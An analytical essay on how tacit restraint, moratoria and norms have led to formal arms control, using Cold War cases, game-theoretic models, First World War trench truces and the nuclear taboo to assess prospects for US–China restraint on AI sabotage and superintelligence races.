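# From Tacit Norms and Informal Codes to Formal Limits on AI

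## Tacit restraint, informal understandings and treaties

Hostile governments sometimes refrain from harmful acts that no treaty forbids. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first printed in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) noted, among other Cold War examples, that the United States and the Soviet Union did not jam each other's military communications or wage a secret undersea war of attrition. Governments later wrote some such restraints into treaties, but many were never formalized, and some broke down.

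Rival states that cannot agree on a treaty limiting artificial intelligence (AI) today could begin by showing restraint without a signed agreement, find that it works, and put the arrangement in writing later. This is a hopeful hypothesis, and several of the best-known cases fit it only in part.

The two acts that matter most for AI are a bid for superintelligence and AI sabotage. In a bid for superintelligence, a government tries to be first to build AI much better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, or lets a company try, to gain a decisive advantage. AI sabotage is any action to damage, delay or corrupt a rival's AI project, from a cyberattack to a missile strike on a data center. A government that expects to lose the race has a reason to sabotage the leader, and one proposed deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on that threat. The rivals are chiefly the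 United States and China. *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (Kühn and Williams, 2024) recounts that their presidents agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to keep talking about emerging technologies and crisis escalation. The American summary of the meeting stressed that the two countries were in competition. China has joined many multilateral arms control regimes but avoids bilateral deals that limit particular weapons, so the two countries have no existing bilateral treaty of this kind to extend to AI.

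### What counts as tacit restraint

A state exercises tacit restraint when it could take an action and would gain from it, but holds back because it expects a rival to hold back too, without any explicit agreement between them. Outsiders see only that the state did not act, which can happen for other reasons.

States often give up weapons they don't much want. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reviewed past attempts at arms control in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) and observed that many of the successes concern weapons that are not particularly effective. An army loses little, for example, by giving up bullets that leave glass shards in the body. Poison gas is a stronger example of restraint, because gas is useful. Even the threat of it forces enemy troops to wear masks that impair their sight, breathing and aim. Most states have still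 done without it, partly for fear of retaliation in kind.

Apparent restraint can also result from what is counted. Between 1966 and 1979, four American presidents did not increase the number of long-range missiles deployed on land and in submarines. Bunn and Holloway (1998) exclude this case from *Arms Control without Treaties?*, a history of arms control by unilateral steps, because the United States was fitting its missiles with several warheads each in those years and, as far as they know, neither invited nor wanted anything from Moscow in return.

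The neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon that kills more by radiation than by blast, is a poor example of mutual restraint because the Soviet Union did not have one. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite American and Soviet restraint in deploying it as a tacit understanding. But in Bunn and Holloway's account, the Carter administration wanted to cancel the weapon and asked for a Soviet concession in some other field, since the Soviet Union had no neutron bomb to cancel. The United States rejected a Soviet offer of mutual renunciation as inadequate, then kept the bombs out of Germany anyway.

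Deterrence is harder to distinguish from tacit restraint. A deterred state refrains because its rival would punish it, whether or not the rival also refrains. According to CNAS, Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill soldiers found with one. Britain and France gave up nothing in exchange, so this was deterrence. In tacit restraint, the main penalty for a breach is that the rival stops holding back too. The two are hard to tell apart when the punishment would be the same act. Early in the Second World War, according to Lamberth and Scharre, Hitler held off bombing British cities for fear that Britain would bomb German ones. With AI, a government that leaves a rival's data centers alone because it fears a war is deterred, while one that does so because the rival has so far left its data centers alone is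 practicing tacit restraint.

### Schelling and Halperin's conception of arms control

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, did more than any other book to define the field. It used "arms control" more broadly than the usual sense of signed treaties that cut weapons. The book starts from the premise that a country's military relation with its potential enemies "is not one of pure conflict and opposition", because both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, hold down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limit the violence if war comes anyway. Michael Krepon, who wrote a history of nuclear arms control, says in *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, that the book covers unilateral initiatives and tacit arrangements as well as negotiated ones, and allows for more weapons of some types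 as well as fewer. Robert Bowie, whom Krepon quotes in *Defining Arms Control* (2009), defined it more narrowly at the time as "any agreement among several powers" to regulate their military capability.

Schelling's 1960 essay gives the reasoning behind the wide view. The United States and the Soviet Union had by then stopped testing nuclear weapons without detailed negotiation, inspections or a document to ratify. Each was giving up better technology, and each would probably start again if the other did. Schelling argued that the main sanction behind any arms control agreement is the expectation that each side will abstain only if the other does. That sanction was already at work, so he called the halt "a genuine instance" of arms control. He conceded that it was tentative and conditional, but said a signed agreement might be too.

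The answer is only half convincing. Both arrangements were conditional, but the pause in nuclear testing was much easier to drop than the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defenses against missiles. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States soon followed, while the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

None of this required trust. Ancient despots exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass while hating each other. Schelling thought open distrust might even help, since rivals who pretend to trust each other find it harder to see what they have in common.

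The tacit understandings Schelling could find concerned what the two sides did with their weapons more than what they possessed. The possible exception was civil defense, which he suspected Washington neglected partly for fear of starting a new race. AI sabotage is something a state does to a rival, while superintelligence is something it builds, so if Schelling's pattern holds, tacit restraint from sabotage has more precedent than tacit restraint from building.

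### From tacit restraint to a treaty in force

Bunn and Holloway divide arms control into three forms, from the strongest obligation to the weakest. A treaty creates a legal duty, an informal written agreement creates a political one, and a reciprocated unilateral step may create only an expectation, a word they follow with a question mark. A more detailed scale has seven steps.

Tacit restraint is the least formal kind of limit. In Schelling's day, American and Soviet bombers on patrol seemed to stay behind certain lines that the other side could recognize, and each air force conveyed the rule by following it. Such restraint needs nobody's approval, but it is easy to misread. Schelling imagined the United States building more missile submarines because they can survive a surprise attack and so need not fire first, and being willing to continue only if Moscow made a similar choice. Moscow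 might notice the additional submarines without recognizing the restraint they were meant to signal.

An unwritten understanding is somewhat clearer than tacit restraint because governments discuss its terms, in conversation or by private message, though they sign no text. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, and the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin arranged that American missiles would leave Turkey after Soviet missiles had left Cuba, on condition that Moscow kept the deal secret. Each side knew what the other expected, but hardly anyone else did.

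A moratorium is a state's public promise to stop an activity. The state can revoke it at will and often makes it conditional on what others do. The nuclear test halt that Schelling admired was a moratorium. Khrushchev stopped Soviet tests in March 1958 but reserved the right to resume if the other nuclear powers did not follow, and Eisenhower's halt that November would last only as long as the Soviets did not test. Citizens and third countries can notice when a government goes back on such a promise. But each government writes its own, so the terms may differ.

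A code of conduct is a set of detailed, jointly agreed rules on how states carry out an activity. It does not limit whether they do it or how much. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set safety rules for encounters between American and Soviet warships, but it did not limit how many ships either navy could build or sail. Although it was a signed agreement between governments, it ranks this low on the scale because it limits so little.

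A political declaration is a written statement of principle or intent that creates a political but not a legal obligation. In January 2022, the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva (2025) think such declarations prepare the ground for treaties, and point out that the summit that produced the original statement also laid the groundwork for the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. This does not show that the statement led to the treaty. Other governments can still quote a declaration back at its signatories.

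A signed treaty sets out precise limits and, usually, the means of checking them, but most of its obligations do not take effect until it is ratified. Since the 1990s, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has lacked the ratifications it needs to enter into force. The United States and China have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A state may still practise observance without force, which means keeping to a treaty that was never ratified, has not entered into force or has expired.

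A treaty in force adds a full legal duty to comply, and often inspections and a body to settle disputes. New START, concluded in 2010, limited how many warheads the United States and Russia could deploy, and set up inspections and a joint commission. It was the last arms control agreement between the two countries, and it expired on 5 February 2026, as RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026) records. But Fella and colleagues note that the strategic arms agreements of the 1970s contained little or no verification, and each side relied on its own intelligence to watch the other.

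A norm is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, and a state that breaks it is expected to justify itself. A taboo is a norm so strong that it rules the act out before anyone weighs the advantages and disadvantages. Both can develop around a treaty or an unwritten practice, so they do not have a step of their own. Codification means turning a practice or understanding into an agreed written text, which may be non-binding and so need not be a treaty.

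States do not always take these steps in order. Bunn and Holloway describe seven main attempts at reciprocal restraint during the Cold War. On their account, four fed at least in part into a treaty on the same subject: restraint on nuclear testing, on weapons in orbit, on attacks against spy satellites and on missile defenses. The other three, Khrushchev's troop cuts, the Cuba and Turkey withdrawals and the moratorium on anti-satellite tests, did not. The testing case is mixed, since the 1958 halt collapsed and a separate pause in 1963 came just before the treaty. Four out of seven is encouraging, but Bunn and Holloway chose the attempts they found most important, and quieter failures may have left less of a record.

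### How much the legal form matters

Lamberth and Scharre conclude that legal status has little effect on whether arms control succeeds, and that states comply because of reciprocity, the fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind. Their best evidence is James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991. Treaties often helped states coordinate on whether and how to hold back, but a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

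That evidence concerns armies already at war. Limits on what states build in peacetime raise a different problem, because a rival has to find out what is happening inside factories and laboratories. A legal framework helps with this. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, points out that without one, states find it difficult to conduct on-site inspections and exchange sensitive data, have no settled procedure for disputes, and can abandon their commitments more easily. However, informal measures are cheaper, quicker to negotiate and easier to adapt to new technology, and they do not need ratification.

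Treaties put a state's reputation behind its promise, as *Why are some international agreements informal?* (2009) explains, so governments that want a weaker, less visible commitment sometimes choose informal agreements. An informal promise about AI would therefore be easier to obtain than a treaty, but it would also give a rival less evidence of whether the government meant it.

### Behavioral arms control

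Recent writers have returned to the wide conception of 1961, mostly because the narrow one has stopped producing results. Kühn and Williams declare classical nuclear arms control dead. Three major nuclear powers now compete, AI has so many civilian uses that traditional regulation may not suit it, and partisanship in Congress has made it hard for any American president to conclude and keep a treaty. Kühn and Williams propose "behavioral arms control," which uses informal initiatives to reduce military risk by addressing actions that can lead to escalation and leaving capabilities aside.

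Kühn and Williams propose an informal framework that works through joint or unilateral declarations. It is modeled on the 1991 exchange in which Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced large withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty. It focuses on responsible behavior, such as where forces deploy and how they exercise, and covers more countries and technologies than the old bilateral treaties did. Kühn and Williams hope it can serve as a bridge until formal limits become possible again. This is a modern form of the same hypothesis about tacit restraint.

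Some of the proposals come close to a rule against AI sabotage. Kühn and Williams want Washington and Beijing to discourage cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. Péczeli suggests a political commitment to the same effect, which would be hard to verify and backed by the threat of a response in kind. A promise not to sabotage a rival's AI data centers would have much the same structure. The approach offers far less against a bid for superintelligence, because building superintelligence is development, and Péczeli says arms control should aim to limit only the most destabilizing applications of emerging technologies, not their development.

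Kühn and Williams also ask who would decide which behavior is responsible under their own proposal. The United States and its allies have led most of the recent initiatives, and research on informal institutions suggests that these constrain powerful states less than formal ones do. Kühn and Williams cite scholars who find that Beijing sees American offers of bilateral arms control as a way to undermine China's deterrent. They also cite an American commission that judged China would refuse any talks that lock in a US or Russian advantage. An American proposal that both countries stop short of superintelligence would probably meet the same suspicion, especially if the United States were ahead when it made the offer.

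## How rivals can hold back without an agreement

Two governments that distrust each other may both be better off if both hold back, even though each is tempted to cheat. Game theorists model this as a prisoner's dilemma. The political scientist James Fearon notes that a repeated version of the game became a common model of arms races, in which the cooperative outcome represents an arms control agreement. The same mathematics applies when the two sides have no agreement.

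### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and repeatedly

Each of two states chooses to hold back or to cheat. A state that cheats alone gets the best payoff, T. If both hold back, each gets R. If both cheat, each gets P, and a state that holds back while its rival cheats gets the worst payoff, S. Suppose T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. If its rival holds back, a state gets 5 by cheating and 3 by holding back. If its rival cheats, it gets 1 by cheating and 0 by holding back. Cheating gives the higher payoff in both cases, so both states cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

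If the states meet repeatedly, a state that cheats in one round may lose its rival's restraint in later rounds. How much this deters cheating depends on the discount factor, δ, and on q, the chance in each round that the rival notices cheating and retaliates. The discount factor is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is low for a government that is impatient or expects the rivalry to end soon. We assume that once the rival retaliates, it never holds back again and both sides get P from then on.

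A state that cheats gains T − R at once. If the rival notices, the cheater gets P instead of R in every later round. A loss of R − P per round, starting in the next round, is worth (R − P) × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) today, which adds up to (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ). The loss comes only with probability q, so restraint pays when

δq(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R,

or, after dividing both sides by R − P,

δq/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

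The condition is the same whether a state plans to cheat once or to keep cheating until its rival notices. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side equals 1. Raising T to 20, to represent a prize that would nearly decide the contest, makes it 8.5. The last column of the table expresses δ as the number of rounds that a perfectly patient government would have to expect the rivalry to last.

| T | q | Lowest δ for restraint | Expected length of rivalry |
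|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 rounds |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 5 rounds |
| 5 | 0.1 | about 0.91 | 11 rounds |
| 20 | 1 | about 0.89 | 9.5 rounds |
| 20 | 0.25 | about 0.97 | 35 rounds |

Quadrupling the prize does about as much damage as cutting the chance of detection from certainty to one in ten. A large prize combined with poor detection is much worse than either alone. (With T at 20 and S at 0, the two states would actually do best by taking turns at cheating. The standard definition of the game excludes this, which here requires S to be below −14. That is plausible if the loser ends up at the winner's mercy.)

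The length of a round also matters. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, point out that if a state can respond to its rival's move after a week, each round should be modelled as lasting a week. A government that values next year's payoffs at 80% of this year's has a δ of 0.8 if it needs a year to respond, but more than 0.99 if it needs a week. Faster detection therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, even when the chance of detection per round stays the same.

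S affects whether a state trusts its rival in the first place. It does not appear in the condition, which covers only the temptation to cheat on a rival that is expected to hold back. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argues that cooperation is more likely when a state loses little if its rival exploits it, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. States need a reason to expect cooperation because permanent mutual cheating is also stable, in that neither state gains by being the only one to stop.

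### What the model leaves out

A rival may retaliate for a breach that never happened. If f is the chance of such a false alarm in each round while both states are holding back, the condition becomes δ(q − f)/(1 − δ(1 − f)) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P). When f is 5%, restraint collapses after 20 rounds on average even if nobody cheats. At T = 5 and q = 0.25, the lowest workable δ rises from 0.8 to about 0.87. At T = 20 and the same q, no δ below 1 is high enough. Forgiving the rival sooner doesn't solve the problem, because a shorter punishment also deters less.

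Restraint also depends on whether both sides see the same warning signs. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) studies a state that claims resources and a rival that sees the claim only imperfectly. If the game repeats and both see the same signal, the rival can deter aggressive claims. If only the rival sees it, deterrence may be impossible. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, similarly find that public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict. A government that detects a breach through secret intelligence therefore has a reason to show its evidence. But Péczeli notes that, without agreed inspections, making the evidence public may reveal how the government gathers intelligence.

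Rivals are rarely equal, and the condition must hold for each separately. Suppose one state expects to do well in an open race, so its P is 2.5 while its rival's is still 1. With T = 5 and certain detection, the rival needs a δ of only 0.5, but the confident state needs 0.8. The state with less to lose from a breakdown therefore limits how much restraint both can sustain.

In the T = 20 example, the cheater still faces a rival that can retaliate. If cheating let a state eliminate its rival, it would face no retaliation and keep the prize in every later round, so patience would become a reason to cheat. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) models two states that arm, then either divide a resource or fight over it. If neither can eliminate the other, sufficiently patient states can sustain a disarmed peace. If the winner of a fight sometimes gets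 the chance to eliminate the loser for good, more patience makes that peace harder to sustain, and very patient states arm heavily and fight. Cooperation becomes possible again, often in cycles, if the loser can recover. The model assumes that states see each other's arms perfectly and that diplomacy never fails, so incentives alone produce this result. Whether superintelligence would let a state eliminate its rivals for good is disputed.

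Even when a fight would not eliminate a rival, repeated encounters do not always favor peace. *The Costs of Conflict* describes 2010 work in which McBride and Skaperdas developed and experimentally tested a model where the prospect of meeting again makes conflict more likely. An armed peace costs money in every round, so a fight may look cheaper than paying for that peace indefinitely.

Finally, the model treats each state as a single player. Downs and colleagues list "problems of control" among the sources of uncertainty in an arms race. An intelligence agency, a local commander or a company may break a restraint that its government wants to keep. The rival sees a breach whether or not the government ordered it, and the threat of retaliation does little to deter people who will not suffer the consequences.

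### Why tacit limits are simple

States that want to hold back must still settle on which actions to avoid. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) explains how people can do this without talking. They look for a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each to expect the other to choose it too.

Schelling tested the idea on small, informal samples. In one game, two players who could not communicate each chose heads or tails and won nothing unless they matched. Matching on heads paid the first player $3 and the second $2, and matching on tails paid the reverse. Sixteen of 22 first players chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 second players, although matching on tails would have paid them more. In another game, two commanders each had to draw a line dividing a map without communicating, and any overlap or gap between their lines meant a clash. Well over half the players on each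 side drew their line exactly along the river, and the rest drew almost as many different lines as there were people. A road would have worked as well in principle, but the map had several roads and only one river.

According to Schelling, tacit limits on war work in the same way, so they must differ from the alternatives in kind and not just in degree. The armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas. They could in theory have allowed it only against soldiers, only for defense or only after a warning, and some of those rules might have been fairer. But two enemies guessing separately how much gas to allow, where and when would probably reach different answers, whereas a rule of "no gas" needs no further definition. Likewise, in Korea the line between atomic and other weapons was easy to recognize, but a limit on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to settle without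 talking.

A simple line also holds better under pressure. In Schelling's example, a negotiator who retreats from demanding 60% to demanding 50% can plausibly stop there, but at 49% the other side will expect the retreat to continue. The negotiator can defend a focal point by asking, "If not here, where?" In the repeated game, a qualitative line makes a rival more likely to recognize a breach and less likely to raise a false alarm. Under a ban on all gas, for example, a single shell breaks the rule, and there is no permitted amount to argue over.

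Focal points have drawbacks. They can favor one side, and the other may have to accept that because no other focal point is available. They also weaken as the situation gets more complicated. When Schelling asked people to split a tax bill and told them only the two incomes, most split it in proportion to income. When he added family size, spending habits and other facts, most fell back on equal shares. Schelling says the theory helps to identify the likely terms of a tacit agreement but is little help in judging how likely one is.

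The restraint on gas was not purely tacit either, because the 1925 Geneva Protocol had already outlawed chemical weapons in war and every European participant had signed it. In a later version of his passage, quoted in the Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling says that the protocol does not by itself explain the restraint. It gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to, under threat of retaliation in kind. The written agreement came before the mutual restraint, whereas the hope for AI is that restraint will come first and lead to a written agreement.

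For AI, "no attacks on data centers" is an all-or-nothing limit like "no gas", although it would be unclear whether it covered a cyber intrusion that only steals information. A cap on the computing power used to train a model is closer to "some gas", because it is a matter of degree. Governments that never discuss the cap have little reason to choose the same number, even though round numbers attract negotiators. Models also improve by degrees, so it is not obvious where "no superintelligence" would set the limit, even though it sounds like a qualitative one.

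### Live and let live in the trenches

Restraint can develop even between armies at war. On quiet stretches of the Western Front in the First World War, British and German soldiers often avoided killing each other for long periods. In *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod treats this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most of the evidence comes from the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who used diaries, letters and reminiscences from nearly all of the 57 British divisions.

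The players were battalions of about a thousand men. Weakening the enemy would help a battalion if a major battle came, so shooting to kill was the better choice in the short run whatever the other side did. But the same units faced each other for extended periods, and both preferred quiet to an equal exchange of casualties. The high commands had little to cooperate over, because the Allies thought equal losses would exhaust Germany first, which made one side's loss nearly the other's gain at the national level.

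The truces began in small ways. Both sides brought up rations after dark, and each noticed that the other left the food parties alone. Bad weather stopped the fighting in some places, and sometimes nobody resumed it when the rain ended. Soldiers also arranged truces by shouting, but officers could easily detect and punish these, so the truces that lasted were unspoken. Turning their understanding into formal rules would have destroyed it, so the men had good reason to keep it informal.

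German snipers showed that their restraint was not weakness by shooting at a spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. If one side went too far, the other often fired back two or three shots for each one it received. This did not usually escalate, partly because many shots missed and partly because the first side tended not to retaliate in turn. Battalions rotated about every eight days, and the departing troops explained the local rules to their replacements.

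The artillery threatened the peace because gunners were far less exposed to retaliation than the infantry, and the infantry could not control them. Infantrymen therefore gave the artillery's forward observers delicacies and asked them not to start trouble. After one salvo, a German from a Saxon unit climbed onto the parapet to apologize to the British and blamed the Prussian artillery.

Headquarters on both sides wanted the truces to end, but a general could not easily tell who was shooting to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no-man's-land. British commanders then began ordering raids, in which between ten and two hundred men attacked an enemy trench. Soldiers could not fake a raid, because it produced prisoners if it succeeded and casualties if it failed. Retaliation now came on orders from above and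 no longer died down, and the truces collapsed. The British command had ordered the raids to show its French allies that it was doing its part, not to break the truces.

A post on the political science site Good Authority argues that Axelrod misapplies game theory to the trenches, and notes that Joanne Gowa made the same point in a 1986 review. His argument does rely heavily on the assumption that a battalion gained by shooting first. If firing mainly drew return fire, the soldiers faced no real dilemma. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about*, objects that attacks and retaliation sometimes occurred without escalating, which does not fit the usual account of two sides copying each other's last move. The evidence that soldiers held back, and that raids ended the practice, does not depend on whether Axelrod applied game theory correctly.

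### Misread signals

Opposing battalions could see within hours whether the other side had returned a favor, but governments in an arms race usually wait longer and see less of what their rivals do. George Downs and David Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (1987), define tacit bargaining as an attempt to influence a rival's policy through behavior, without relying on diplomatic exchanges. It differs from coercion because the outcome depends on some voluntary action by both sides.

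A rival may be willing to reciprocate a gesture of restraint, or it may prefer an arms race to mutual restraint, which game theorists call Deadlock. For a state in Deadlock, the payoff from an arms race (P) is higher than the payoff from mutual restraint (R), so restraint isn't worthwhile however much weight (δ) the state gives to future payoffs. The state making the first move often cannot tell which kind of rival it faces.

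Downs and Rocke simulated an arms race to see how cooperative gestures fare. In one strategy, cautious reciprocity, the rival answers a gesture with a smaller one. Suppose both states have been adding six missiles a year and the first cuts its increase to two. A cautious rival cuts its own increase by half as much, to four. The rival may consider this friendly, but the first state sees that the rival is still adding twice as many missiles.

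Misperception makes this worse. Downs and Rocke built a misperception bias into the simulation. They thought assuming a smaller bias would have been historically naive, but a larger one made tacit bargaining almost impossible. Tacit bargaining therefore works only if governments read each other fairly accurately, which hostile governments often fail to do.

One remedy is to make a gesture too large to miss. Downs and Rocke cite a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin for the United States to halve its nuclear forces temporarily. It would send half its submarines to the Antarctic, pile 20 meters of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos and mothball half its strategic bombers. It would then invite the Soviet Union to do the same within six weeks, and make the cut permanent if Moscow agreed. The United States could have reversed these steps, which limited the harm if it had misjudged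 Moscow. But the plan relied on an explicit invitation and a deadline. Without them, Soviet analysts would have had to work out whether the United States had sent submarines to the Antarctic as a peace offer or to patrol a new area.

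## The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. Fear of retaliation partly explains this. But the United States lost the Vietnam War and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, although neither enemy had any. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) argues that people came to regard using nuclear weapons as wrong, and that this belief made their use less likely.

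### How a habit becomes a prohibition

Tannenwald defines the taboo as a belief about nuclear use, so a long record of non-use does not prove that it exists. She uses declassified records, memoirs and interviews to study what American officials said when they considered using the bomb. If only material considerations mattered, these sources should show officials discussing targets, stockpiles and the risk of a wider war. If a taboo influenced them, some should have complained about it or rejected nuclear use without weighing the consequences.

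Officials can treat other people's revulsion at nuclear weapons as a drawback of using them, or they can share that revulsion. Only officials who share it rule out nuclear use before weighing it, as the strict definition of a taboo requires. In Tannenwald's account, American policy moved from the first attitude towards the second over about forty years, and the burden of proof shifted. In 1945, the few officials with doubts about bombing Japan had to make the case against it, and they failed. By 1991, anyone who proposed using nuclear weapons had to justify even raising the subject.

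### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

In Korea, the United States faced a possible military disaster after Chinese troops entered the war in late 1950, and the Soviet Union could do little to threaten American territory. When President Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was considering atomic weapons, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington. A State Department official had already warned that the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". The Joint Chiefs of Staff also objected on military grounds, because they had few bombs to spare from the defense of Europe, saw few useful targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Tannenwald doubts that these were purely military judgments, because officers who wanted to use the bomb tended to find many useful targets.

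President Eisenhower did want to use atomic weapons. The American stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, so scarcity was no longer a constraint. His National Security Council discussed the question seven times in the spring of 1953, and at one meeting he agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". This is Tannenwald's best evidence that the norm existed, because both men resented it and were speaking privately to their advisers. It is weaker evidence that the norm determined the outcome. In May the council approved a contingency plan that included atomic attacks on China, but the Chinese agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan.

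The evidence from Vietnam comes closer to showing a true taboo. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, described to State Department planners hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion to propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives at the enemy, so the target would suffer only conventional damage. In one version the nuclear explosion would occur in the United States. The planners opposed every version. Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off any nuclear explosive in war, whatever it did and wherever it went off.

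American leaders also had practical reasons for restraint in Vietnam. The main one was the risk of war with China, which the Joint Chiefs thought smaller than civilian officials did. President Nixon had few moral scruples about the bomb. In 1969 his aides drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for a massive escalation, while a separate secret study examined nuclear strikes on North Vietnam's rail links with China. Nixon canceled Duck Hook after huge antiwar protests that October. Tannenwald infers that other people's abhorrence of nuclear weapons restrained him. But the protesters opposed the war as a whole and would have objected to a purely conventional escalation too.

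Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush decided that the United States would not use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical ones. His chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said of the nuclear option, "we just don't do things like that." The United States also had enough conventional force to win without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald accepts this, but argues that the country had such good alternatives partly because nuclear weapons had become unacceptable. Her argument is plausible but hard to test, because an army that bought other weapons on account of the taboo will later appear not to have needed nuclear ones.

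Despite the taboo, American officials made veiled nuclear threats against Iraq that they had no intention of carrying out. Tannenwald thinks the taboo may also have made other kinds of destruction easier to accept. Coalition bombing wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians later died of disease and shortages.

### Tradition, deterrence and lack of need

Another political scientist, T. V. Paul, offers a less demanding explanation in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009). Paul thinks "taboo" is too strong a word for something that nuclear states still plan and prepare to do. He describes an informal tradition that leaders keep up largely because breaking it would damage their country's reputation and set a precedent for others. Leaders who follow such a tradition still weigh the consequences, and could break it if the stakes were high enough.

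Eisenhower, Dulles and Nixon fit Paul's account better than they fit a strict taboo, while Cohen's audience fits Tannenwald's account. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for much of the Vietnam War, falls between the taboo and a simple lack of need. In 1997 he insisted that world opinion had nothing to do with the decision not to use nuclear weapons, and that using them would have been neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable.

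Realists, who explain what states do by power and material interest, think non-use can be explained without a taboo or a tradition. They argue that deterrence kept the two superpowers from attacking each other, and that practical obstacles explain why nuclear weapons were not used in wars against weaker enemies. Tannenwald's own history includes such an obstacle in every case. Eisenhower is the hardest case for realists, because he thought atomic weapons cheap and useful, worried little about Soviet retaliation, and still complained that a taboo stood in his way. Tannenwald claims only that the norm was a necessary part of the explanation, and her evidence supports this fairly well for the United States. She concedes that an open democracy may be an easy case, so much less can be concluded from her evidence about Moscow or Beijing.

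The three explanations also lead to different predictions. A small, accurate nuclear weapon that killed few civilians would remove one practical objection to nuclear use and might do less damage to a state's reputation. If Cohen's planners were typical, a taboo would still rule out its use.

### The survey experiments

Officials rarely have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so several researchers have put the choice to the public. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory, and varied each strike's chance of success. When the chances were equal, only about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike was half as likely to succeed, about half preferred the nuclear one. They concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear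 weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness.

Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) made the choice harsher. In July 2015 the polling firm YouGov gave a representative sample of Americans a mock news story, described in detail in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017). In the story, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the number who died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, but the invasion stalls after 10,000 American deaths. The president can either march on Tehran and lose 20,000 more soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender.

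Among people offered a choice between the invasion and a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, 55.6% preferred the strike. That share was 47.7% when the expected toll was two million. At either death toll, about 59% said they would approve if the president ordered the strike. Sagan's widely repeated figure of 60%, which appears in Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017), therefore measures willingness to back a president, which is higher than support for the strike as a first choice.

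A third group could choose a conventional attack that would also kill 100,000 civilians, and 67% preferred it to the invasion. That is about 11 percentage points more than preferred the nuclear attack, which is a rough measure of how much the word "nuclear" matters when the deaths are the same. The gap suggests some special aversion to nuclear weapons, but one far too weak to count as a taboo across the whole public.

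Critics have mostly objected to the survey design. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated the question about conventional bombing with variations and concluded that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians and that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. According to UMass Amherst, where Carpenter teaches, over 80% agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack, and respondents who were first asked to think about law and ethics were much less likely to approve the strike. This shows that public support depends on how the question is introduced, but the evidence concerns civilian immunity more than nuclear weapons.

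*Breaking Bad: How Survey Experiments Prime Americans for War Crimes* attributes some of the support found in the experiments to their design. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that fictitious scenarios leave out real political stakes. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, their reply to Carpenter and Montgomery, Sagan and Valentino call the support they found deeply troubling and say they had themselves proposed research on ways to reduce it.

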